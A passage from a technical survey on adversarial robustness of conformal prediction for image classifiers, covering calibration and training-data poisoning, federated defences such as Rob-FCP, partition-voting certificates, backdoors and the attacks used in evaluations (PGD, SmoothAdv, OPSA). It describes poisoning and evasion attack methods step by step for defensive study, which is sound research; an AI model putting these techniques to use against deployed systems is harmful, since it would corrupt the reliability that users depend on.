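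The standard robust version of risk control requires the worst-case loss over the perturbation set for every calibration example. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that finding this loss is itself a certification problem, and proposes proxy certificates that require less computation and have marginal guarantees.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) addresses network security, where an attacker can control some features of the traffic but not others. If the score depends only on features outside the attacker's control, an attack doesn't change it, so M is zero and the threshold stays the same. The paper calls this an exact guarantee, in contrast to methods that bound how far a score can move.

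This guarantee depends on a correct list of the features that the attacker cannot change. The paper's algorithm identifies them empirically, because nobody has published the full dependencies among traffic features. If the algorithm wrongly treats a feature as fixed, an attacker could change that feature to shift the score, and the threshold would not account for the shift.

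## What changes when the attacker can alter training or calibration data?

The methods above all compute their threshold from clean calibration data. An attacker who can alter that data can remove true labels from prediction sets without changing any test inputs. Poisoning only the training data normally leaves average coverage intact, but it can still change individual prediction sets.

### Five altered calibration scores

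In the animal example, the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores. Suppose an attacker changes five of the nine scores above the threshold to very low ones, for example by relabelling pictures. If the model gives a husky picture a probability of 0.97 for wolf and 0.02 for husky, the picture's score is 0.98. Changing its label to "wolf" lowers the score to 0.03.

The five altered scores are now the lowest, so the 90th smallest score is the one that used to be 85th. A new picture's true label scores at or below that score with probability 85/100, so coverage falls from 90% to 85%.

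A user who knows that at most five scores have changed can restore the guarantee by using the 95th smallest poisoned score as the threshold. Only 89 clean scores lie below the original threshold, and the attacker can add at most five more, so the 95th score can't be lower than the original threshold. For k altered scores, the user moves k places up the list. This makes the prediction sets larger when nobody has attacked, since the 95th of 99 clean scores gives 95% coverage. With 99 scores, the user can correct for at most nine changes this way. Correcting for ten would require a 100th score, so the method would have to return every label.

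This correction helps an attacker who wants to enlarge the sets. Suppose the attacker gives five pictures labels to which the model assigns almost no probability, so that their scores are close to 1 and take ranks 95 to 99. The ordinary threshold rises at most to the old 95th score, but the corrected threshold becomes one of the attacker's scores, and every set then includes nearly every label.

The loss of coverage depends heavily on whether the attacker can choose which examples to alter. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, study a model in which bad data replace calibration examples at random. If five of the 99 scores are random replacements with very low values, the threshold is the 85th smallest of the 94 remaining clean scores, and coverage is 85/95, or 89.5%. Coverage therefore falls by half a percentage point, compared with five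 points when the attacker chooses which five scores to alter.

In this model, calibrating at an error rate of α(1 − δ) restores the guarantee, where δ is the contaminated share. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the user calibrates for 90.5% coverage instead of 95%. Zhang and colleagues credit the formula to Barber and colleagues and prove that no weaker correction works in general for large samples. They also show that bad data can make regression intervals arbitrarily long once δ reaches α, which for 90% coverage means a tenth of the calibration data.

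Accidental labelling errors are less dangerous than deliberate ones. A random wrong label usually fits the image badly, so it raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger instead of reducing coverage.

### Calibration poisoning in CAS

Moving k places up the list guards against an attacker who can give an altered example any score. An attacker who can only add faint noise to a picture, or only change its label, has less control over the score, so the user can set a lower threshold.

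CAS, the smoothing method that uses the whole distribution of scores, takes advantage of this. Zargarbashi and colleagues start from the user's calibration set, which may be poisoned. They consider every set that differs from it in at most k examples, within the limits on each change, and take the highest threshold that any of these sets produces. The clean set is one of them, so this threshold is at least as high as the clean one.

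This optimisation problem has two versions. When the attacker alters features, each of the k images can change by at most a given distance, and the smoothing bounds limit how much its score can change as a result. When the attacker alters labels, the solver searches for the k relabellings that raise the threshold most. Both versions are mixed-integer linear programs, and an ordinary solver can solve them in a few minutes because calibration sets are small.

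On CIFAR-10, with a target of 90%, an attacker who changed one or two labels had these effects:

| Labels changed | Ordinary coverage | CAS coverage | CAS set size on clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

The drop of 2.5 points for a single label is puzzling, because the paper describes calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples. Altering one score among 100 should cause a drop of about one percentage point.

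Prediction sets stay small when the defence has to protect against only a few altered calibration images. With three altered images and a radius of 0.12, sets contained an average of 1.84 of the ten possible labels. When the attacker could alter every calibration image, the average was 3.17 at the same radius and 7.32 at a radius of 0.25.

### Rob-FCP: when some participants lie

In federated conformal prediction, several institutions calibrate a shared model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital computes scores for its own patients and sends a summary to a central server, which finds a common threshold. A dishonest hospital can report false scores without tampering with any patient data.

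Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, propose a defence called Rob-FCP. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may send anything.) It works as follows:

1. Each participant divides the range of scores into bins and sends a histogram, the share of its scores in each bin.
2. The server measures the distance between every pair of histograms.
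3. If there are K honest participants, the server averages each participant's distance to its K − 1 nearest neighbours.
4. It keeps the K participants with the lowest averages and computes the threshold from their histograms.

Honest participants must be in the majority. The server also has to know how much data each participant holds, so that nobody can gain influence by overstating its size. If the server doesn't know how many participants are dishonest, a separate procedure estimates the number.

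With 40% of participants dishonest and a target of 90%, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| False scores reported | Unprotected: coverage, set size | Rob-FCP: coverage, set size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest possible | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 |
| Highest possible | 100%, 10 | 89.2%, 2.35 |
| True scores plus random noise | 97.0%, 3.86 | 92.1%, 2.62 |

The unprotected figures fit the model of random replacement, because dishonest participants control only their own share of the data. If 40% of the scores are as low as possible, the threshold falls where 50 of every 60 honest scores lie below it, which gives 83.3% coverage. If 40% are as high as possible, they exceed the 10% of scores that can lie above the threshold, so every set contains every label.

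A participant who reports scores close to the honest ones can escape detection, but Kang and colleagues argue that such reports can't shift the threshold much. Their theorem subtracts three penalties from the target coverage: for sampling error in the histograms, for genuine differences between honest participants, and for the detail lost by sorting scores into bins.

The penalties can be very large for small participants. With six honest and four dishonest hospitals, 1,000 calibration examples each, ten bins, and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the sampling penalty in the formula is about 13, and any value above 0.9 makes the bound useless. The reported bounds are close to the measured coverage on one image dataset, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for hospitals of this size, so the evidence for Rob-FCP there is experimental.

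### Li and colleagues' attack on training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, describe what they believe is the first poisoning attack designed for conformal prediction. It shrinks or enlarges the prediction sets of inputs the attacker chooses, while trying to keep the predicted label correct and the true label in the set. If the attack shrinks a set, a doctor who uses set size to decide which cases need a closer look could trust an answer that should have raised doubts.

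The attacker can add a limited number of altered examples to the training data, for instance by publishing pictures that a developer later collects. They can't alter test inputs. They don't know the victim's parameters, training procedure or training data, but they have a separate dataset from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a comparable model. The paper also considers a white-box attacker, who knows the training data and the network architecture.

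The attack is a two-level optimisation problem. At the outer level, the attacker looks for poisoned examples P that change the target sets as much as possible. At the inner level, the victim trains a model on whatever data the attacker has supplied:

θ(P) = the parameters that minimise the training loss on the clean data and P together.

Every change to P changes the trained model, so solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the network at each step. The attack also needs gradients, which a set's size doesn't have, because it is a whole number that depends on a ranked list. Li and colleagues get around these problems in three ways:

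- They replace the set size with a sum of the gaps between the scores of the labels they want to move and the calibration scores. This sum changes smoothly.
- They optimise against the nearby model on which the poison works least well, so that the attack survives a different random start or different training settings.
- They estimate the effect of the poison on the parameters with a formula instead of retraining.

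The simpler of two such formulas took 19 minutes for a 2% poisoning budget, compared with 495 minutes for MetaPoison, an existing optimisation method.

In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 2% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The target coverage was 90%. The researchers tested each set of poisoned examples on eight newly initialised models and repeated every experiment ten times.

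When the score was one minus the probability, the attack reduced the average number of labels in the target inputs' sets by 48%, from 2.0 to about 1.04. This is nearly the largest reduction possible, because a non-empty set has at least one label. With another common score, the average fell by 54%, from 2.84 to about 1.3. Adding random noise to the same number of training pictures also shrank the sets, though by less than 32%, so the attack's design doesn't account for all of the reduction.

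RSCP, the smoothing method built to resist altered test inputs, did no better, with a reduction of 49%. Its noise limits how much a score can change when an attacker alters the input, but here the input stays the same and the network that computes the score has changed.

The next table shows how much the target sets shrank when the victim used three existing defences against poisoning. MaxUp trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each picture. Adversarial poisoning trains the model on poisoned examples that the defender makes. EPIC detects and removes suspicious training examples.

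| Defence | Ordinary conformal prediction | RSCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 49% |
| MaxUp | 34% | 26% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 39% | 24% |
| EPIC | 38% | 38% |

The 46% comes from the faster version of the attack and the 48% above from the slower one. Li and colleagues conclude that existing defences are ineffective. This is fair for ordinary conformal prediction, but two of the three defences roughly halved the attack's effect on RSCP. None of the three was built for this attack.

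### Why a coverage check misses the attack

On CIFAR-10, the poisoned model's overall coverage was similar to the clean model's, and most predicted labels stayed the same. A user who measured only coverage and accuracy would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The attack is designed to leave the true label in the set, so coverage stays the same and can't be used to detect it. Average set size is not much better if the targeted inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs go from two labels to one, the average falls by 0.01.

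Calibration can hide even an attack that removes true labels from prediction sets. The user calibrates after training, so the threshold adjusts to the poisoned model and brings average coverage back to 90%. For example, if the attack cuts coverage to 60% for one class out of ten and the other nine have 93.3%, the average is still 90%. Li and colleagues note that an attacker could use their method to create such unequal coverage.

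Poisoned training data can break average coverage too, if the attacker knows the calibration set. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that such an attacker could make the model behave differently on the calibration examples than on new ones. For instance, the attacker could add copies of the calibration images to the training data. The model would fit them unusually well, which would lower their scores and therefore the threshold.

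### Voting across partitions

The strongest guarantees against poisoned training data come from limiting how much of the system any one example can influence. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation does this for ordinary classifiers. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and returns the class with the most votes.

A hash function, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, assigns each picture to a part. The assignment depends only on the picture, so adding or removing one picture affects one part and changes at most one vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that this argument doesn't require the examples to be independent of each other.

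Suppose 100 networks vote, with 60 for wolf, 30 for husky and 10 for other classes. Each poisoned example can turn at most one wolf vote into a husky vote, which narrows the lead of 30 by two. After 14 changes, wolf still leads by 46 to 44, so no attack with 14 added, removed or relabelled pictures can change the answer.

This calculation wastes information by counting only each network's first choice and by assuming that a single poisoned example is enough to change a network's vote. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, address the first problem by adding a second round of voting between the two leading classes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses the second by calculating how resistant each network is to changed labels, then finding the fewest label changes that would flip enough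 votes to overturn the result.

### Reliable prediction sets

Scholten and Günnemann's reliable prediction sets (RPS) method extends partitioning to conformal prediction. Its guarantee applies to each prediction set separately instead of to average coverage. A set is *coverage reliable* if no permitted attack can remove a label from it, and *size reliable* if no permitted attack can add one. An attack like Li and colleagues' would have to remove or add labels.

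The attacker may add, delete or relabel a stated number of training and calibration examples. Altering a picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, but the alteration can be as large as the attacker likes. RPS deals with the two kinds of data as follows:

1. Divide the training data into parts with a hash function and train one classifier on each.
2. Compute a label's score from the share of classifiers that vote for it. More votes mean a lower nonconformity score.
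3. Divide the calibration data into parts in the same way and compute a separate threshold from each.
4. Build one prediction set per threshold, and return the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

With 22 calibration parts and 90% coverage, "enough" means at least 18 of the 22 sets. An attacker can therefore remove a label that appears in all 22 sets by corrupting five of them, but not by corrupting four. Adding a label that appears in none of them is much harder, because the attacker would have to corrupt 18.

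Poisoned training data are harder to deal with because they affect both the calibration scores and the test scores. For each example, RPS computes the highest and lowest scores the attacker could produce by switching the permitted number of votes. It uses these to find the highest and lowest possible thresholds, and it certifies the prediction set if no label could cross the threshold even in the worst combination of score and threshold.

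The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 calibration pictures and gave these results:

| Poisoned data | Parts | Changes allowed | Guarantee | Sets certified | Average set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | 22 | 4 | No label removed | over 93% | 0.94 |
| Calibration | 22 | 15 | No label added | over 87% | 0.94 |
| Training | 100 | 4 | No label removed | over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3 of each | No label removed | over 31% | 3.41 |

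Protecting the calibration data barely increases set size. But an average set size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets were empty, and an empty set is coverage reliable by definition because it has no labels to remove.

Protecting the training data more than triples the size of the prediction sets, because each of the 100 classifiers learns from only about 500 images. Scholten and Günnemann say that the loss of accuracy is worse on larger datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and affects certified defences against poisoning in general.

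The protection is also small compared with known attacks. Li and colleagues' budget of 2% is about 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas RPS certifies a third of its sets against four changes. RPS might still withstand their attack, since a certificate assumes the worst possible use of every change, but its guarantee doesn't rule out failure.

The claim that the majority set keeps 90% coverage on clean data has a weak point. The requirement of 18 out of 22 comes from a binomial distribution, which assumes that the 22 sets include the true label independently. But all the sets are built for the same picture, so an unusual picture tends to make many of them miss the true label at once. With nine calibration pictures in each part, the fewest the method allows, coverage on clean data would be only about 84%. The experiments had about 45 pictures in each part, and the measured coverage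 was 90.2%. The certificates against poisoning don't rely on this step.

Partitioning has led to at least one more conformal method, EnCP (Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and colleagues describe as a partition-and-vote defence against limited poisoning of training or calibration data.

### Poisoning a smoothed classifier

An attacker can also weaken a certified defence against altered test inputs by poisoning the training data. Mehra and colleagues showed in 2021 that such poisoning can reduce the certified radius of smoothed classifiers.

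This is possible because the radius depends on the class probabilities. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a radius of 0.64. If poisoned data lower the network's confidence on noisy pictures, so that the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the radius falls to 0.42. The predicted class stays the same, and accuracy may not change.

Each certificate is still correct because it describes the model after training. Checking the proof would therefore not reveal the poisoning, just as checking coverage does not reveal Li and colleagues' attack. To detect the poisoning, the user would have to know what certified radius a model trained on clean data would have reached.

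Smoothing can also protect against changes to the training data if the noise is added to that data. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) trains many classifiers on copies of the training data with randomly changed labels, then predicts the class with the most votes. The larger the winning margin, the more labels an attacker can change without changing the prediction. Other kinds of noise give guarantees against other kinds of poisoning.

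### Attacks at more than one stage

An attacker who can alter both calibration data and test inputs can lower the threshold and then raise the true label's score. CAS handles this by combining its two defences, which works because the threshold for poisoned data stays valid however the user bounds the test scores.

In the animal example, protection against altered data makes the prediction set larger even when nobody has attacked. Suppose the user allows for five altered calibration scores and for test scores that rise by up to 0.08. If the 95th smallest calibration score is 0.90, the cut-off is 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.02, so the set for the clean wolf photograph grows from {wolf, husky} without protection to all four animals.

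A backdoor attack places a trigger in both the training data and the test input. For ordinary classifiers, *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) trains networks on separate parts of the data, runs an existing evasion certificate on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Voting limits the effect of networks that learned from poisoned data, while the certificates ensure that the trigger can't change the votes of the others. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses smoothing instead. It trains many models, each on a random sample of the training data with noise added to the images and labels, and certifies the result of their vote.

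The prediction-set methods in the previous section already give some protection against backdoors, because their coverage guarantees hold for any classifier, including one with a backdoor. If the calibration set is clean and the trigger lies within the certified radius, average coverage stays at its target. A visible trigger, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph, would usually be too large. Prediction sets for pictures with the trigger could then omit the true label, while coverage on clean pictures remained normal.

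Recent work combining backdoors and conformal methods has mostly used conformal methods to detect backdoors. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) tests whether two datasets lead to different conformal prediction sets, which would suggest tampering with one of them. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) looks for poisoned image-caption pairs by comparing suspect pairs with a reference set of poisoned ones. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection for triggers within a range of sizes and sets its cut-off from a quantile of a calibration set. A detector calibrated this way needs trustworthy calibration data as much as conformal prediction sets do.

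The next table shows which stages each guarantee covers. "Any" means that average coverage holds for every model that the attacker hasn't fitted to the calibration set.

| Method | Training data | Calibration data | Test input | What the guarantee protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSCP+, BinCP, VRCP, lip-rcp | Any | Must be clean | Within a radius | Average coverage |
| CAS, combined version | Any | Up to k altered examples | Within a radius | Average coverage |
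| Rob-FCP | Any | A dishonest minority of participants | Must be clean | Average coverage |
| Reliable prediction sets | A few changes | A few changes | Must be clean | Labels in each set |
| Deep partition aggregation | A limited number of changes | Not used | Must be clean | Predicted class |
| PECAN | A limited number of changes | Not used | Within a radius | Predicted class |

CAS comes closest to addressing all three stages, but only for average coverage. None of these methods guarantees the contents of an individual prediction set when the attacker can also alter the test input.

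## Which attacks do published evaluations use, and why are others left out?

The guarantees above hold against the worst permitted change, but the accompanying experiments try only a few ways of finding it. In the papers discussed here, nearly all the attacks on test inputs are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), and they stay within the limit that the guarantee already covers. The papers' text supports two explanations for leaving out other attacks, and three more explanations are inferences.

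### PGD

PGD searches the ball around an input for the point where the model does worst. Madry and colleagues popularised it in 2017. The attacker needs white-box access and the true label, and repeats two moves:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability of the true label. Move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the input has left the ball of radius ε, move it back to the nearest point inside.

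With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps. Further steps let the attacker correct pixels that moved in the wrong direction. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of 8/255.

PGD comes from research on classifiers, but it can also be used to attack coverage. If the nonconformity score is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true label, any change that raises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, also raises the score. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, because maximizing the true label's score gives the best chance of exceeding it.

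This makes PGD well suited to attacking VRCP–C, which compares the ordinary score with a fixed threshold. VRCP–I instead runs a verifier over the region around the altered input and uses the resulting upper bound on p. An adaptive attacker would try to lower that bound, which PGD does not target.

Jeary and colleagues attacked both versions with 100 steps of PGD. The target coverage was 90%.

| Data and radius | Ordinary coverage | VRCP–I: coverage, set size | VRCP–C: coverage, set size |
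| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | 87.8% | 98.6%, 4.5 of 10 | 99.5%, 5.0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.02 | 89.0% | 97.1%, 22.5 of 100 | 98.3%, 23.7 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ2, 0.02 | 88.6% | 95.8%, 72.5 of 200 | 96.5%, 77.8 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.001 | 87.2% | 94.7%, 2.3 of 10 | 93.1%, 2.3 of 10 |

These tests are mild, because even without any defence, coverage was at most 2.8 percentage points below the target.

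If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole units, so it couldn't record a change this small. The paper gives a single PGD step size, 1/255, which is almost four times the radius. If that setting applies to the ℓ∞ test, every step overshoots the ball and the attack can't make fine adjustments.

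The same paper's harsher regression tests use FGSM to attack a model that predicts an interval for the total reward simulated agents will collect. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to between 75% and 84% on the three tasks, while VRCP–I's coverage was at least 96%. FGSM takes only one step, so a multi-step attack such as PGD might have lowered ordinary conformal prediction's coverage further.

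### PGD through the noise

Plain PGD is poorly suited to attacking randomised smoothing because it follows the gradient at the input itself, not at the noisy copies that determine the smoothed score. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy typically lies about 28 units from the original (0.5 × √3,072), more than 100 times an attack radius of 0.25. The gradient at the original may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour that far away.

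Salman and colleagues published the usual remedy in 2019. At each step, the attacker makes several noisy copies of the current input, averages the true label's probability over them, and follows the gradient of −ln of this average. Yan and colleagues call this attack SmoothAdv, and Zargarbashi and colleagues call it PGDSmooth.

In the paper that introduced RCP1, Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked smoothed methods with the smoothed version of PGD and ordinary conformal prediction with plain PGD. They report that the smoothed version is stronger against smoothed scores, but give no figures for the difference. An evaluation that uses only plain PGD may therefore make a smoothed method look more robust than it is. Jeary and colleagues name only PGD in their comparison with RSCP+, but this hardly affects their result there, because RSCP+ without its additions returned every label.

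Yan and colleagues followed Gendler and colleagues' procedure, using SmoothAdv to test RSCP. They again set the target coverage at 90%. "Transformed" refers to their post-training transformation.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | RSCP: coverage, set size | RSCP, transformed: coverage, set size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.125 | 93.5%, 2.1 | 90.9%, 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.125 | 93.4%, 14.3 | 90.9%, 10.8 |
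| ImageNet, 0.25 | 94.1%, 16.6 | 90.5%, 8.5 |

RSCP met its coverage target in every test, despite the flaw in its proof, but the transformed version did so by a much smaller margin. On ImageNet, an attack that lowered the transformed version's coverage by another 0.6 points would take it below the target, and RSCP has no valid guarantee that rules out such an attack.

SmoothAdv suits RSCP with the score 1 − p because lowering the average probability is the same as raising the average score. It suits BinCP and RCP1 less well because they depend on how often a noisy copy passes a cut-off rather than on an average score.

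Suppose a copy passes if the true label has a probability of at least 0.15, and two copies have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.16. Lowering the first to 0.60 reduces the average by 0.15, but both copies still pass. Lowering the second to 0.14 reduces the average by only 0.01 but halves the share that pass. An attacker who knew this rule would concentrate on copies near the cut-off, but SmoothAdv adapts to the noise and not to the rule.

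### OPSA: attacking set size

An attacker who wants to make prediction sets uselessly large needs a different objective. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) proposes OPSA ("optimal size attack"), which tries to enlarge the set without knowing the threshold or the error rate α.

Like Li and colleagues' poisoning attack, OPSA replaces the set size with a quantity that changes smoothly. Let f(k) be the network's raw output for label k and f(y) its raw output for the true label. The attacker maximises the sum, over all labels, of

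sigmoid((f(k) − f(y)) / T).

As in lip-rcp, T controls how steep the sigmoid is. A term is close to 1 if the model rates label k well above the true label, and close to 0 if it rates label k well below it. The sum is therefore a soft count of the labels rated above the true one, plus a constant 0.5 from the true label itself.

OPSA in effect replaces the unknown threshold with the true label's score. This is reasonable because a set that only just includes the true label contains exactly the labels that fit at least as well as the true label. Like PGD, OPSA starts at a random point in the ball, steps along the gradient, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

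The wolf photograph shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose the attacker can change it into either of two pictures, A or B. The threshold is 0.85, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be in the prediction set, and T is 1.

| Picture | Wolf | Husky | Coyote | Fox | PGD's loss | OPSA's count | Prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.09 | wolf, husky |
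| A | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 1.78 | husky |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.39 | 1.97 | all four |

PGD favours confident wrong answers, while OPSA favours prediction sets that contain the true label but are uninformative. If a test measured only coverage, the uninformative sets would count as a success for the defence. However, OPSA may also reduce coverage, because it doesn't try to keep the true label in the set.

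Earlier work relied on attacks built for classifiers. According to Bao and colleagues, *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard attacks such as PGD can undermine conformal prediction. Liu and colleagues also proposed a defence based on adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. Their version discourages uncertain predictions and weights the training loss by how the model ranks the true label. PGD generates the training examples, so the choice of attack affects the defence as well as its evaluation.

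### Why AutoAttack looks weak on set size

Bao and colleagues compared OPSA with several other attacks, including AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), which has become a standard test for classifiers. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as broken if any changes the predicted class. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the nearest class boundary, and one, Square, is a black-box attack that makes random changes to square patches. Using all four makes the result less dependent on how well any one attack is tuned.

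The next table gives average set sizes at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. TRADES is an existing adversarial training method, and OPSA-AT is Bao and colleagues' own method, which trains on OPSA examples.

| Attack | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the same model | OPSA-AT, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.51 | 77.8% | 1.24 | 8.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.96 | 50.8% | 3.24 | 32.1 |
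| PGD, 40 steps | 3.97 | 50.8% | 3.24 | 32.0 |
| Square | 2.16 | 54.5% | 1.90 | 11.6 |
| AutoAttack | 2.66 | 48.7% | 2.36 | 13.7 |
| OPSA, 10 steps | 4.02 | 51.6% | 3.11 | 32.3 |

AutoAttack reduced accuracy the most but enlarged prediction sets much less than PGD did, probably because it leaves most images unchanged. In its standard form, AutoAttack returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if the attack can't change a correct prediction. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 48.7%, so AutoAttack would have altered only about 29% of the images. PGD alters every image, including many that keep their predicted class but gain extra labels in their prediction sets.

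If this explanation is right, AutoAttack produces small prediction sets because of its goal, and their size is little evidence of its strength. An evaluator who ran only AutoAttack, believing it to be the strongest available test, would underestimate how much attacks can enlarge the sets.

OPSA's advantage over PGD is small. It made sets about 1.5% larger than 10-step PGD did for TRADES on CIFAR-10, and 4% larger for MART, another form of adversarial training (5.40 labels compared with 5.19). PGD produced larger sets than OPSA against OPSA-AT. However, OPSA takes little computing time. In Bao and colleagues' timing test on a TRADES model for CIFAR-100, it took 25 seconds, compared with 19 for 10-step PGD and 2,017 for AutoAttack.

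Coverage stayed near 90% in all of these tests because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images, which makes the scores exchangeable again. Their description of this setting as challenging is fair for set size, but coverage is easiest to maintain under this kind of attack. In practice, the setting would require either an attacker who can alter the whole calibration set or a defender who calibrates on simulated attacks and correctly guesses the real one.

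When calibration uses attacked images, an attack can also appear to shrink the prediction sets it should enlarge. On mini-ImageNet, a model trained on PGD examples returned an average of 57 labels per clean image but 40 per image attacked with PGD or OPSA. This may be because the attacker uses the true label to compute each change, so the altered images may carry traces of the label that a model trained on such images can learn to recognise.

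All the models in these experiments rely on adversarial training and none has a certificate, so the results don't show how much an attack like OPSA would enlarge the prediction sets of RSCP+, BinCP or VRCP.

### What the evaluations cover

The following table is based on a reading of experiments from papers discussed here and does not cover the whole field. "Adapted" means the attacker's objective accounts for how the particular defence works.

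| Evaluation | Stage | Limit on the attacker | Attack | Goal | Adapted? | Outside the certified set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan and colleagues, RSCP | Test | ℓ2, 0.125 or 0.25 | Smoothed PGD | Remove true label | To the smoothing | No |
| Yan and colleagues, RSCP+ | Test | ℓ2, 0.125 or 0.25 | None; set size only | – | – | – |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, BinCP and RCP1 | Test | ℓ2, several radii | Smoothed PGD | Remove true label | To the smoothing, not the cut-off rule | No |
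| Jeary and colleagues, VRCP for classification | Test | ℓ2, 0.02 or 0.03; ℓ∞, 0.001 | PGD | Remove true label | In effect for VRCP–C, not VRCP–I | No |
| Jeary and colleagues, VRCP for regression | Test | ℓ∞, 0.01 to 0.04 | FGSM | Remove true value | No | No |
| Bao and colleagues, adversarial training | Calibration and test | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD, AutoAttack, OPSA and others | Change class; enlarge set (OPSA) | OPSA, to prediction sets | No certificate |
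| Li and colleagues, RSCP | Training | 2% of images, 16/255 per pixel | Their own poisoning attack | Change set size | To prediction sets | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues, Rob-FCP | Calibration | 40% of participants | Extreme or noisy scores | Reduce coverage or enlarge sets | No | No |

None of the test-input attacks in the table is designed to enlarge a certified method's prediction sets, uses rotation or blur, or tests a robust set beyond its certified radius. The poisoning attack by Li and colleagues is the only attack in the table that falls outside the target method's certificate, because RSCP's guarantee does not cover training data.

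Bao and colleagues also use an ℓ∞ radius about 31 times the one Jeary and colleagues use for images, so a reader can't tell from the two papers how VRCP would perform against the stronger attacker or OPSA-AT against the weaker one.

A column headed "coverage" may refer to clean or attacked inputs. The figures of 92% to 99% quoted earlier for RCP1's CIFAR-10 sets are for clean images, and they rise with the radius because the method becomes more conservative. Zargarbashi and colleagues report coverage under attack separately. Jeary and colleagues' tables give coverage on attacked inputs.

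Some methods assume the attacker doesn't search for a harmful change to the input. According to Yan and colleagues, the guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues' probabilistically robust conformal prediction holds when the change is drawn at random from a specified distribution. PGD finds its change by optimisation, so it falls outside this threat model, however small the change is.

### Reasons that the papers give

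The clearest documented reason for leaving attacks out is that the robustness proof already covers every attack in the perturbation ball. Yan and colleagues report only set sizes for RSCP+, and treat set size as the key metric "since the robustness is guaranteed by our theoretical results". They did run the SmoothAdv attack on RSCP, whose guarantee they had shown to be flawed, and treated the result as an empirical benchmark.

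Massena and colleagues formalise this idea by representing an attack as a function h that turns an input x into another input within distance ε of x. Coverage under attack then depends on h, which the defender doesn't know. The upper and lower limits from their coverage audit hold for every such h. PGD and SmoothAdv are both choices of h, so testing either could only give a coverage value between those limits.

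Massena and colleagues point out that several popular defences without proofs failed once researchers tried more sophisticated attacks, as Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018. Certification was meant to end this cycle of new defences and stronger attacks by giving guarantees "independently from the attack method". Authors who see certificates as the alternative to testing against attacks have little reason to run many attacks. The next section examines whether a proof makes such tests unnecessary.

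Researchers compare robust methods by set size. Massena and colleagues say that a robust method's performance is measured by its ability to provide small, meaningful sets that keep their coverage under bounded changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues measure average set size and empirical coverage, and treat smaller sets as better.

The papers document the choice of metric, but its effect on testing is an inference. If two methods both guarantee 90% coverage, the one with smaller sets ranks higher, and a stronger attack wouldn't change that ranking when set size is measured on clean images. Authors can therefore improve their results by tightening a bound or using a better network, but not by devising a better attack on their own method.

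### Reasons that have to be inferred

Attacking a smoothed method takes a lot of computation because each step runs the network on many noisy copies of the image. With 100 steps, 32 copies per step and 1,000 images, the attack needs 3.2 million forward passes and as many backward passes to compute gradients.

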